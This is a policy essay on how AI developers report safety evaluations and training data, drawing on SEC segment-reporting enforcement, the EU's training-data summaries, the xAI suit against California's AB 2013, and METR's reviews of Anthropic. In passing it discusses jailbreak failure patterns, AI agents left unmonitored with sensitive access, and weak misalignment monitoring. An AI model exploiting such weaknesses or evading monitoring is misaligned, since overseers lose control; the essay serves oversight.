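A developer can remove most of the luck more easily by testing the chosen version again on fresh prompts and publishing that result in the system card. New votes remove luck from an Arena score in the same way. Retesting works only if the developer publishes the second result even when it is disappointing, so the rule should require publication in every case.

*Tests named in advance* prevent a developer from choosing benchmarks after seeing the scores, much as a company cannot report whichever twelve months were its best. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, and found considerable variation. The comparison paper suggests that developers publicly register, in advance, an indicative set of results that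 would signal a substantial rise in risk. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests a stricter version for researchers who use AI models in their studies, in which they register an analysis and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, which they could not have tested beforehand. Neither practice is common, and Reuel and colleagues found that no benchmark in their collection had a link to a registered plan.

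If a rule names a test, developers can train the model to pass it. A drafter can reduce this risk by requiring developers to announce the danger being tested, the number of prompts and the scoring method, while an outside tester keeps the prompts secret and replaces some of them for each release.

When a developer repeats the same tests on its next model, readers can see whether scores fell. OpenAI found that the fast version of GPT-5.2 scored lower than the fast version of GPT-5.1 on the filtered jailbreak test, although some of the errors came from the grading. If OpenAI had replaced this test with a new one and run it only on GPT-5.2, nobody outside the company could have seen the drop.

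But tests become less useful over time in a way that profit figures don't. A profit of 60 means much the same in any year, while a test on which every model scores 99% does little to show which is better. In the card for ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks, OpenAI published results on both its old set of forbidden requests, which recent models handled almost perfectly, and a harder new set. It also announced that it planned to stop publishing results on the old set. A rule should require this overlap in results whenever a developer retires a test.

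Developers should also keep running the retired test and report any clear fall in the score. A test that is too easy to rank good models can still reveal that a model has become worse, and it costs little to run.

Corrections to a test need the same care. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of AI models on Australian medical policy, had six releases between July and October. When it changed the form of nine questions, it reran every model on them. When it corrected an answer key, it rescored the stored replies without running any model. It also stated which releases' scores can be compared. Developers could rescore their models in the same way if they kept each model's replies, even after withdrawing the model.

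These reporting requirements apply only to tests that somebody runs. Every company has a profit or a loss, but a developer that never tests for hacking has no result to report. A rule that covers only how developers report evaluations would therefore reward those that ran the fewest. The rule also has to require a test for each named danger, with a minimum number of prompts.

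## Check the filings and enforce the rule

A developer can complete a well-drafted form and still publish figures that don't match its own records. Auditors and SEC staff check segment notes for such mismatches, and the SEC occasionally takes a company to court. A university research group has done most of the visible checking of training-data summaries, but it sees only what developers publish.

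### How SEC staff question segment notes

A company's auditor has to check the segment note because it is part of the accounts. But merging two segments leaves every total correct, and auditors judge the accounts as a whole, so they may see little to object to.

SEC staff review companies' filings, including their segment reporting, and send a *comment letter* when something looks deficient. The company must then defend its reporting with an explanation and more information, correct the filing, or promise to report differently in future. The SEC publishes the letters, so other companies can see what staff object to.

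Companies that claim to have only one segment often receive SEC staff comments about it. *Staff Comments on Segment Reporting Under ASU 2023-07* (Jenkins, 2025) quotes a law firm's memo saying that staff occasionally ask to see the reports that the chief operating decision maker receives. Checking those reports is the most direct way to test whether a company's published segments match its internal ones, but outsiders can't ask to see them.

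SEC staff have had to ask this for a long time. In March 2001 Robert Bayless, the SEC accountant who had worried about companies' response to SFAS 131, said that "our patience with deficient segment disclosure has been exhausted". Yet in the letters that Wang studied, all from 2004 or later, staff were still asking roughly half of the recipients the same thing.

Wang also found that companies reported more segments after answering the SEC's letters. Analysts' earnings forecasts for these companies became more accurate and agreed more closely with one another, compared with forecasts for companies that had received no letter. The rise in segments is unsurprising because many of the letters asked for it, but the better forecasts suggest that the new segments gave analysts useful information. However, the SEC doesn't choose companies at random. If it tends to write to companies in an unusually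 confusing year, forecasts for them might have improved anyway.

Ideagen's *Segment reporting tops the SEC's agenda for the first time* (2026) reports that segment reporting came up in 117 of the 423 exchanges of letters that began in 2025, or 28%, making it the leading accounting topic. In 2024 it came up in 183 of 975, or 19%. Ideagen attributes the larger share to ASU 2023-07, the amendment that required companies to disclose significant segment expenses.

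The SEC questioned fewer companies about segments in 2025 than in 2024, and slightly fewer than the ten-year average of 127. Segments made up a larger share of its conversations with companies only because the total fell by more than half. Ideagen's figures for companies of different sizes imply that about 140 conversations covered management's general discussion of results, more than covered segments. Ideagen doesn't count that discussion as an accounting topic. Conversations lasted 72 days on average, the longest average in ten years. SEC staff also asked about figures that companies had used in earnings releases and investor calls but left out of their filings.

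Comment letters are an easy way to correct a filing, but they do little to deter a company from merging segments. If the worst likely outcome of merging two segments is a letter asking the company to split them, it can merge them now and separate them when asked.

### Sony and PACCAR

The SEC has occasionally gone further. Sony reported its profitable music business and its loss-making film studio as one entertainment segment. According to the SEC, the combined results obscured the studio's losses, which had reached nearly $1 billion by March 1994. Sony's discussion of its results drew attention to the studio's box-office receipts and awards. In November 1994, Sony wrote off about $2.7 billion of the value it had recorded when it bought the studio.

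In August 1998, Sony paid $1 million to settle an SEC case about what it had said in its discussion of results, rather than its choice of segments. So even if a regulator can't prove that a company chose the wrong unit, it may still be able to show that the company left out information readers needed to understand the merged figure.

In June 2013 the SEC sued PACCAR, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, over which segments it reported. For 2009 PACCAR reported a pre-tax profit of $68 million for its truck segment, which included spare parts. Its executives had separate figures, in which parts earned $542 million and trucks lost $474 million. PACCAR paid $225,000 to settle the case, which also covered accounting errors at its finance subsidiary. Under SFAS 14, PACCAR could have argued that trucks and truck parts were one industry, but under the management approach the test was how its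 executives' own reports divided the business.

Both penalties were tiny compared with the companies' annual sales. Sony's was about 0.002% of its roughly $50 billion, and PACCAR's was about 0.0013% of its $17 billion. The EU can fine companies up to 3% of turnover for breaking its rules on general-purpose AI models. A fine of that size would have been about $1.5 billion for Sony and $510 million for PACCAR.

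Suppose that hiding a loss is worth $5 million to a company, that the SEC catches one case in ten, and that the fine is $1 million. The average fine per hidden loss is then $100,000, and hiding losses pays unless the fine exceeds $50 million. Investors can punish a company more than the regulator does, as when ADM's shares fell 24% in a day, but they may not mind if an AI developer hides a bad safety result. A drafter of an AI rule should therefore rely less on the market and more on fines.

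### Grading the EU's training-data summaries

Nobody audits the training-data summaries that the EU requires. The closest thing to an outside check is the grading by AIAL, the Dublin group that tracks them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method. It splits the Commission's form into 242 questions, so that whether the developer gave its name is one question and whether it gave its contact details is another. An evaluator scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 and weights the score by the question's importance.

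The questions feed into two grades. *Transparency* covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. *Usefulness* covers whether people can find the document and understand it well enough to act on it, for example by making a copyright claim.

In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found only five documents to grade. The Swiss AI Initiative's document for its Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4, which it had not labelled as a public summary, scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft released Phi-4 before August 2025, so its summary isn't due until August 2027.

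By 2 December AIAL had graded 64 of the 80 summaries it had found. No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI got above a C+ for transparency. Nvidia got a B for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 family. The highest grades went to small developers with open models, such as the French company Pleias.

These grades have three limitations. The graders can judge whether an answer is complete but can't see the training data, so a high mark for correctness means only that nothing looked wrong. They count optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward developers that volunteer information, so a developer can lose marks without breaking the rule. Finally, one person scored each summary and another checked the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but this is a weaker test than having two people score independently.

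A developer with simple data can also earn a high grade more easily. Bria trains its image models only on licensed data, about which the form requires little information, and scored 87% and 95% in January. The Swiss initiative's record shows the same effect. Blankvoort and colleagues approached four developers, and only the Swiss initiative replied, promising to take the criticisms into account in its next summary. Its summary for Apertus v1.5 then scored 86 for transparency, against 90 for the original. Part of the drop was in the section on crawled data, which seems not to have applied to the first model.

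The specific omissions AIAL recorded are better evidence than the grades. AIAL reported that by 7 August no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for domain names. Most developers said they used Common Crawl without saying which version, and each version holds different pages. Mistral had not identified its crawlers, so website owners didn't know which ones to block. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which doesn't tell readers whether it used them.

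### What developers and the AI Office have done

In January, Euractiv, a news site that covers EU policy, asked about the missing summaries. Google and OpenAI replied that they were still working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not respond. In March, the online magazine Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published any summaries.

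OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July, four days before the AI Office could begin to enforce the rule and more than three months after the model went on sale. AIAL counted five documents in January, 39 in early August and 80 in December. In August it had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but by December it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. Some of the increase comes from new models and a longer search, but the timing suggests that the prospect of fines made developers file, though not in much detail.

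The Commission can follow up by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining developers, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It began with letters, as the SEC does. More than 30 companies received requests, according to MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that a company must answer a formal request for information from the Commission. If it doesn't, the Commission can send another, and can fine the company if it ignores that too. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the copyright requests had gone to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright, but she did not name them. Anthropic, OpenAI,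 Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

A developer that had published a vague summary and replied politely to informal questions may therefore have received no copyright request. Starting with missing documents is sensible because a missing summary is the easiest breach to prove, but it doesn't settle whether a coarse answer is a breach. The AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary, and the Commission has not publicly said that any particular answer falls short.

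In its most recent reported requests, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 24 November). In an open letter that Uuk also describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urge the EU to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves.

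A regulator could check a developer's summary of its training data by sampling, as auditors do when they pick entries from a ledger and trace each one to an invoice. It could draw random passages from the training software's records of what it fed to the model, and ask the developer which line of the summary covers each one. If pirated books supplied 2% of the text, a sample of 150 passages would have about a 95% chance of including at least one from those books (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). For a source that supplied 0.01%, the regulator would need about 30,000 passages for the same chance. Sampling is therefore practical for finding a large hidden source but impractical for finding a small one, such as a collection of medical records.

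Small sources are more likely to come to light through insiders. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool and a complaint tool. An engineer who knows that a dataset went into a model can tell the regulator if the public summary omits it, which the regulator could not learn from the summary alone.

### Reading OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5

OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is good to practise on because it answers every section of the form, and most of its vague answers result from using a different unit than the form asks for. The table compares the form's questions with OpenAI's answers.

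| Field on the form | Unit asked for | What OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | The name of each | "Text from Common Crawl", with no version |
| Commercial licences | Yes or no, and the kinds of content | "Other", with text, images, video and audio all ticked |
| Other private datasets | The names of any that are publicly known | "N/A", and a one-sentence description of the rest |
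| Web crawling | The most relevant domain names | Five kinds of site |
| Latest data collection | A date | "Some data collected no later than February 2026" |
| User data | Yes or no for this model, and for other products | No for the model, yes for ChatGPT and Codex |
| Synthetic data | Models on the market that wrote it | GPT-5.4, and unnamed internal and outside models |

A newspaper that wants to know whether OpenAI used its articles can search Common Crawl and find them there. But the archive has grown over many years, and OpenAI filtered what it took, so the newspaper learns only that OpenAI could have used the articles. If OpenAI had said which version of the archive it used, the newspaper could at least rule out any articles missing from that version.

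Some of the five categories of site are more informative to site owners than others. One covers academic, research, patent and other technical repositories. Few sites hold patents in bulk, so a patent office could reasonably guess that OpenAI crawled its site. Another is "community and general-interest sites", which could describe a large part of the web, so the owner of a discussion forum can't learn from it whether OpenAI crawled the forum.

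OpenAI gave only kinds of site in its summary, but it almost certainly has the GPT-5.5 training data broken down by domain, at least for crawled pages. It stated elsewhere in the summary that it filtered the data to deal with domains known for persistent copyright infringement, which it could hardly have done without knowing which domains the data came from. The summary doesn't show why OpenAI left the domains out.

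OpenAI's answer of "Other" for licences is less evasive than it looks, because a plain "yes" would have satisfied the form and given readers less information. OpenAI explained that it enters broad partnerships that may include the right to display a partner's content, access to private archives, or both. That fits what its partners have announced. In December 2023, for example, the publisher Axel Springer said that OpenAI would show summaries of its articles in ChatGPT and also use its content for training. But because OpenAI wrote "may", readers can't tell from this field whether any partner's archive went into GPT-5.5. They have to look at the general description at the start of the summary, where OpenAI wrote that the model's text and images included data from partnerships.

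Those two parts of the summary don't match. In the general description, OpenAI said only that the audio and video were publicly available. Further on, it ticked audio and video for partnerships and for user data, and listed both among its private datasets and synthetic data. It may have meant the general description to cover only the main source, or some of the ticks may describe what its agreements allow rather than what it trained on. A regulator could settle the matter by asking how many hours of audio came from each source.

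The "yes" for ChatGPT and Codex is informative, but the "no" for user data probably means little. People can't have talked to GPT-5.5 before OpenAI trained it, so the answer would be "no" at launch. OpenAI also applies its account of the types of data to later releases, so the answer will be wrong if OpenAI trains one of them on conversations with GPT-5.5 and doesn't update the answer.

The wording about February 2026 has a similar gap. The form requires the latest date on which the developer collected data. OpenAI probably meant that collection stopped in February, but "Some data collected no later than February 2026" would be true even if OpenAI had collected other data in April.

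OpenAI named only one crawler, GPTBot, and gave a crawling period that began in about 2018, but it didn't announce GPTBot until August 2023. Before then, website owners could not have known to block a crawler of that name. OpenAI may have applied later blocking instructions to older pages, and it wrote that it does something like this for public datasets. A reviewer should ask which crawler collected the earlier pages and whether OpenAI removed the ones that owners have since blocked.

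AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* reaches a similar view. It gives OpenAI's section on crawled data 73 out of 100 for transparency and 24 for usefulness, and the section on public datasets 50 and 7. OpenAI answered the questions, but its answers give rightsholders little to act on. Better answers are possible, since Nvidia's Nemotron summary scored 100 for usefulness on both sections.

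### A checklist for reviewing a filing

A reviewer who can't see a developer's records can look for five signs that the developer chose its units to hide something. Each sign also has innocent explanations, and asking for a specific piece of information will usually show which explanation is right.

| Sign | How to look for it | Innocent explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit is missing | Compare the filing with the developer's product list and its earlier filings | It isn't due yet, or another document covers it | The name of the document that covers it |
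| A unit is coarser than the rule asks | Read each answer beside the exact question | The question is unclear, or no finer records exist | The list from which the developer wrote its description |
| Units have changed since last time | Put the last two filings side by side | The developer reorganised, or an old test became too easy | The new results in the old units |
| The parts don't add up | Recalculate totals and averages, and compare dates | Rounding, weighting, or data that belongs to two categories | The calculation |
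| The filing doesn't match other statements | Read system cards, press releases and court papers | The statements concern different versions or dates, or use different definitions | A written explanation of the difference |

A missing summary may not break the rule. AIAL lists Claude Opus 4.1 among the models that lack one. Anthropic released it on 5 August 2025, three days after the duty began, but it was an update to Claude Opus 4, which had been on sale since May. If the two share a pre-training run, the Commission's guidelines would treat them as one model, and the summary would not be due until August 2027. The reviewer needs to know only whether they share that run.

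A vague answer about an older model may also be legitimate. The European Commission lets developers leave gaps in the summary for models that were on sale before 2 August 2025 if the information is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. The developer should state and justify any gap there, so a reviewer can accept missing records as an explanation but should expect the summary to include it.

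AIAL's own figures include section scores that don't match the overall score. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as the average of the section scores, but the eight usefulness scores for GPT-5.5 average 58 and the overall score is 47. AIAL has no obvious reason to hide anything, and it most likely gives some sections more weight than others. Many discrepancies in developers' filings will have similarly innocent causes.

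Statements by other people need more caution than the developer's own. AIAL points out that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and that Anthropic's summaries don't identify the domains it scraped. The lawsuit doesn't prove that Anthropic used the comments, but it gives a regulator good reason to ask specifically about Reddit's domain.

Before judging one developer, a reviewer should check how its competitors answered the same question. AIAL found in August that no developer had named the sites it crawled, though the group included companies with very different data, legal risks and competitors. When no developer answers a question properly, the question is probably flawed, or developers don't expect anyone to enforce the requirement. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of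 the "top 10 percent" requirement after the Commission published the form. If a question is unclear, the regulator should clarify it, set a date for new answers, and fine only those developers that still name kinds of site instead of the sites themselves.

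## Decide who sees the detail and what it costs

The remedies so far would make developers publish much more detail, which would have drawbacks for them and for other people. A drafter can reduce these drawbacks by having developers give some of the detail only to a regulator or an outside reviewer, but the public must then trust whoever sees it.

### What happened to the companies that objected

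*Proprietary Costs, Agency Costs, and the Heterogeneity in the Economic Consequences* compares companies that lobbied against SFAS 131 with control companies. The lobbying companies that warned of competitive harm tended to be small, profitable and growing, and their operating performance got worse after the change. The decline was greater at small companies with little room to merge segments, and at companies that faced strong competition. These are the companies that would be hurt most if rivals used the new figures.

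The companies that had lobbied for other reasons did better after the change and allocated money among their businesses more efficiently. That fits the agency cost motive. A general downturn would have hurt both groups, so the contrast between them is stronger evidence than the decline alone. But small companies with unusually high profits often lose part of their lead anyway, and a control group corrects for this only if its members started out equally profitable. The abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so a drafter can't use it to calculate how much secrecy is worth.

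*Is Silence Golden?* (Jayaraman and Wu, 2019) examined whether managers learn less from their company's share price when it discloses more, a drawback unrelated to rivals. Traders who research a company move its share price when they buy or sell. If the shares fall after the company announces a new factory, the traders may know of a coming glut. When the company publishes more, traders gain less from doing their own research, so the price may reflect less that managers don't already know. Jayaraman and Wu found that diversified companies' investment responded less to their share prices after SFAS 131. This drawback matters little for AI disclosure, since few developers would use a share price to choose a dataset.

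Berger and Hann measured moderate gains. Analysts' forecast errors fell by about a fifth, and the newly revealed internal transfers fell by half. These gains went to readers of the accounts generally, while the competitive harm fell on a recognisable group of small companies. This supports an exception for companies like those much more than a coarse reporting rule for everyone.

Disclosure that hurts a company can still benefit the public. If a rival sees high profits in a segment and enters the market, customers pay less. The public loses only if companies stop investing because they expect others to copy them.

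### What finer AI disclosure could cost

Developers have the best case for keeping the *data mixture* secret, meaning the proportions of each kind of text in the training data. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on trial runs and learns that its model works best with 30% code, 12% mathematics and 58% web text. A rival that reads those percentages saves much of the $100 million, while one that reads only "between a quarter and a half code" still has to run most of the trials. The shares of data from each source, such as the developer's own crawl, licences and data brokers, reveal far less about the mixture.

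Detailed safety results can help attackers. If a model refuses 460 of 500 hacking prompts, the developer can safely publish the 92% refusal rate. But publishing that 35 of the 40 failures involved the same way of phrasing the request would show attackers what to try. The developer needs to fix that weakness, and a regulator needs to know about it, before it becomes public.

Disclosing finer units can also expose people who never dealt with the developer. A list of scraped sites might include a forum for 40 people with a rare disease, and publishing its address could bring strangers to it.

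Filing costs weigh more heavily on small developers. A filing that costs $50,000 to prepare is 1% of the budget of a company that spends $5 million a year, but a negligible share for one that spends $10 billion. The lobbying study also points to the problem that a start-up with one model and one unusual dataset has no other data to combine it with, so any accurate description may reveal its trade secret. Small developers with open models have less reason to worry about disclosure, which helps explain why they earn the best grades for their EU summaries.

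Disclosures can also contain too much detail for readers to use. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that American home loans come with 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers without curbing predatory lending. A developer could deliberately overwhelm readers by listing thousands of sources in no useful order. Penalties can also encourage over-reporting. After a US law required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty. A developer could likewise tick "yes" for personal data, copyrighted data and every other sensitive category, whatever it had used.

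Shen and colleagues suggest writing disclosures for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to everyone else. The blogger thezvi explained one in *Anthropic Risk Report*, which goes through the report Anthropic published in August 2026 on the dangers of its models. The post lists an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources, which Anthropic had reported in subsection 5.2.5, where few customers would have looked. When a disclosure is too detailed for most readers, the developer should therefore have to add a short summary at the front that includes the worst results, and keep the detail behind it.

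### Three gaps between disclosure and its purpose

Shen and colleagues identify three fallacies in data transparency policy, each a gap between what lawmakers hope a rule will achieve and what it can achieve.

The *specification gap* is the difference between a rule's purpose and the facts it requires developers to disclose. Suppose a rule is meant to let a novelist find out whether a developer trained on her book. She needs *membership access*, meaning she can submit the book and get a yes or a no. A statement that the data includes copyrighted works doesn't help her, because nearly every large dataset includes them. Shen and colleagues say that no current policy requires membership access. They also match other purposes to minimum disclosures. For example, an auditor needs a large random sample, or the full dataset, to judge whether the data represents the population.

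The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what a disclosure law requires and what happens to those who ignore it. US food labeling has had such a gap. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet it later gave up random checks. Between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. California's AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. The state would probably have to use its general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 20 systems, the total would be at most $50,000. An honest disclosure could bring a copyright suit that costs far more, so a developer might rationally choose the penalty.

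The *impact gap* is the gap between publishing information and any change in behaviour. For example, customers can't punish a developer for its data practices if every good model is built using the same practices.

Shen and colleagues also argue that fine-grained claims about data are technically hard to verify. A model can train on a book without ever repeating it, so failing to extract the text doesn't show that the book was absent from the training data. Extracting the text doesn't prove that the book was included either, because models sometimes produce passages word for word that were not in their training data. The same article may also be in several datasets, so a tester can't tell which one supplied it. Testers can also check only for items they think of, which makes it very hard to show that a list is complete.

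Even with the full dataset, an inspector has to define what counts as a novelist's work, because a search for the novelist's sentences will miss a paraphrase or a translation.

Shen and colleagues conclude that a law should not require disclosures that nobody can verify unless it also creates the means to verify them. That is sensible, but verification is difficult mostly for outsiders who have only the model. A regulator that can sample the developer's training records doesn't need to infer anything from the model's answers. The difficulty is therefore a strong reason to give someone access to the records. It does little to justify letting developers answer in broad categories, because an engineer inside the company can more easily recognise and report a false statement when it is precise.

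### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

A federal appeals court is now considering whether an American state may force developers to publish such facts. xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argues that the state is compelling it to speak, destroying its property and enforcing a law too vague to follow. The suit relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

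xAI based its property argument on trade secrets, saying that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. It also said that the law shows competitors how it builds its models. The bill's author, Jacqui Irwin, had argued that the documentation would let consumers compare competing systems, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

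Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March to suspend the law, holding only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. A commentary on Mondaq stresses that he did not rule the law constitutional. xAI appealed, and in its 15 May brief it called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*).

Several groups filed briefs for California in July. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control what the public knows about their systems and that transparency laws can break this monopoly. The institute wants governments to have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. Twenty-eight scholars and civil society groups joined Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which also supports the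 state. The appeal court had not ruled by 28 November.

A drafter who fixes one of xAI's complaints about the act can make the other worse. The act asks only for a "high-level summary", which makes it vague but also makes it hard to show that the act destroys a secret. OpenAI complied with a single page that no competitor could use, but consumers can't use it to compare OpenAI's systems either, so the act hasn't achieved Irwin's purpose. Requiring each dataset's name and size would answer the complaint about vagueness but strengthen the one about property. Requiring developers to send the sensitive part to a regulator in confidence would weaken both complaints, because developers would know what to file and competitors would not see it.

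### Four ways to limit who sees the detail

Developers could give full detail to a regulator and a summary to the public. The Census Bureau's confidential plant records are a good precedent, since researchers could use them to study how companies merged segments without naming any company. An AI regulator could publish similar statistics, such as how many developers combined a weak danger category with a strong one, but the public would not learn which developers did it. Outsiders also couldn't catch what the regulator missed, and Shen and colleagues doubt that agencies have the AI expertise to check such filings. Publishing the regulator's questions and the developers' replies with the secrets removed, much as the SEC publishes its comment letters, would at least show whether the regulator was questioning developers.

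*Answers on request about a named domain.* If a drafter makes the European Commission's recommendation compulsory, the developer should answer only people who prove that they control the site, for example by placing a code on it. Otherwise, a competitor could submit a million addresses and reconstruct the whole list. The answers don't help people who don't know to ask. They can also mislead, because a novelist may get a truthful "no" about her own site even though the developer took her book from somebody else's. A regulator that holds the full list could check for false answers by asking some site owners to submit requests and comparing the replies with the list.

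*Delayed publication.* A data mixture loses value as models improve. At OpenAI's recent pace, a mixture published after a year would describe a model that the company had already replaced several times. Delay works badly for safety results, because customers need them while they are using the model. It can also hurt copyright owners, who generally have three years to sue in the United States, because a long delay could use up much of that period.

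A developer can let independent experts read its internal evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies this by arguing that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. The company said in October that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much this arrangement can add and what it leaves out.

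### What METR saw and what it could tell

Anthropic wrote a public and an internal version of its August 2026 risk report. METR staff read the internal version and published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

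A careful reader of the public version would therefore have rated the monitoring too highly, with no way to find out. Readers learned from the review that the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, but they didn't get the examples, so they can't judge how much weaker it was. They also can't judge whether Anthropic withheld the examples because they would help attackers or because they were embarrassing.

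The terms also gave Anthropic the right to veto publication and redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's check. Still, a rule should not depend on the developer's goodwill. If a company can veto bad reviews, the published reviews are a selected sample, like the best of 27 variants.

METR had more access for its next project, but the public saw less of the evidence. About two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that the company was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence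 METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers.

That reason is harder to dismiss than ordinary commercial secrecy, because faster competition between developers may be dangerous. But secrecy also protects the company's lead, and outsiders can't weigh the two effects without seeing the evidence.

The same project found a small case of a true figure reported too coarsely. The public risk report said that AI had not yet made Anthropic's research faster "by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. "Less than 2" could mean anything from no effect to 1.97. Publishing "about 2" would have told readers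 more while giving competitors almost no useful information.

Reviewers can also catch plain errors. In its May review of an earlier report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, and said the report itself did not adequately support that conclusion.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works on such investigations at METR, argues that reviewers should publish evidence as well as verdicts. Cotra points out that if they publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a demanding reviewer from a friendly one. Readers must trust reviewers not to lie, but they should not also have to trust every judgment call. Cotra accepts that redactions make complete openness impossible.

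METR's experience suggests that a rule on outside review should guarantee reviewers the right to say whether the developer redacted material and whether their findings depended on it. METR had that right with Anthropic. It also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, which the rule should guarantee too. The developer shouldn't control the scope of the review. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. A ban on job talks during a review would deal with the first problem, and a regulator that appoints the reviewers and guarantees their access would remove the second.

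### Match each detail to the harm it could do

A drafter can use different arrangements for different kinds of detail in the same filing. The table matches each kind with the narrowest audience that its risks justify.

| Detail | Who sees it at once | What other people get |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate for each named danger | Everyone | |
| Prompts that got past the safeguards | Regulator and outside reviewers | The number of failures, and a description once the developer has fixed them |
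| Exact mixture of text by subject | Regulator | Broad ranges now, exact figures after a year |
| Scraped web domains | Everyone, except for sites that would expose private people | Answers to the owners of the withheld sites |
| A small developer's one unusual dataset | Regulator | Its size, kind and legal basis, and its name after a year |

Developers will ask for the narrowest audience, so the rule should make publication the default and require a reason for each item withheld. Claiming "competitive harm" for a whole page should not be enough. The developer should have to say which item a rival could use and how. The public filing should keep a labelled line for every withheld item, so readers can count them.

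The regulator can then check a random sample of the reasons for withholding. If a developer withholds 200 items, a quarter of them without good reason, a sample of 20 has about a 0.2% chance of including none of the unjustified ones. When the regulator finds a bad reason, it should make the developer publish that item and justify withholding each of the 180 unexamined items. Withholding everything would then be risky for developers.
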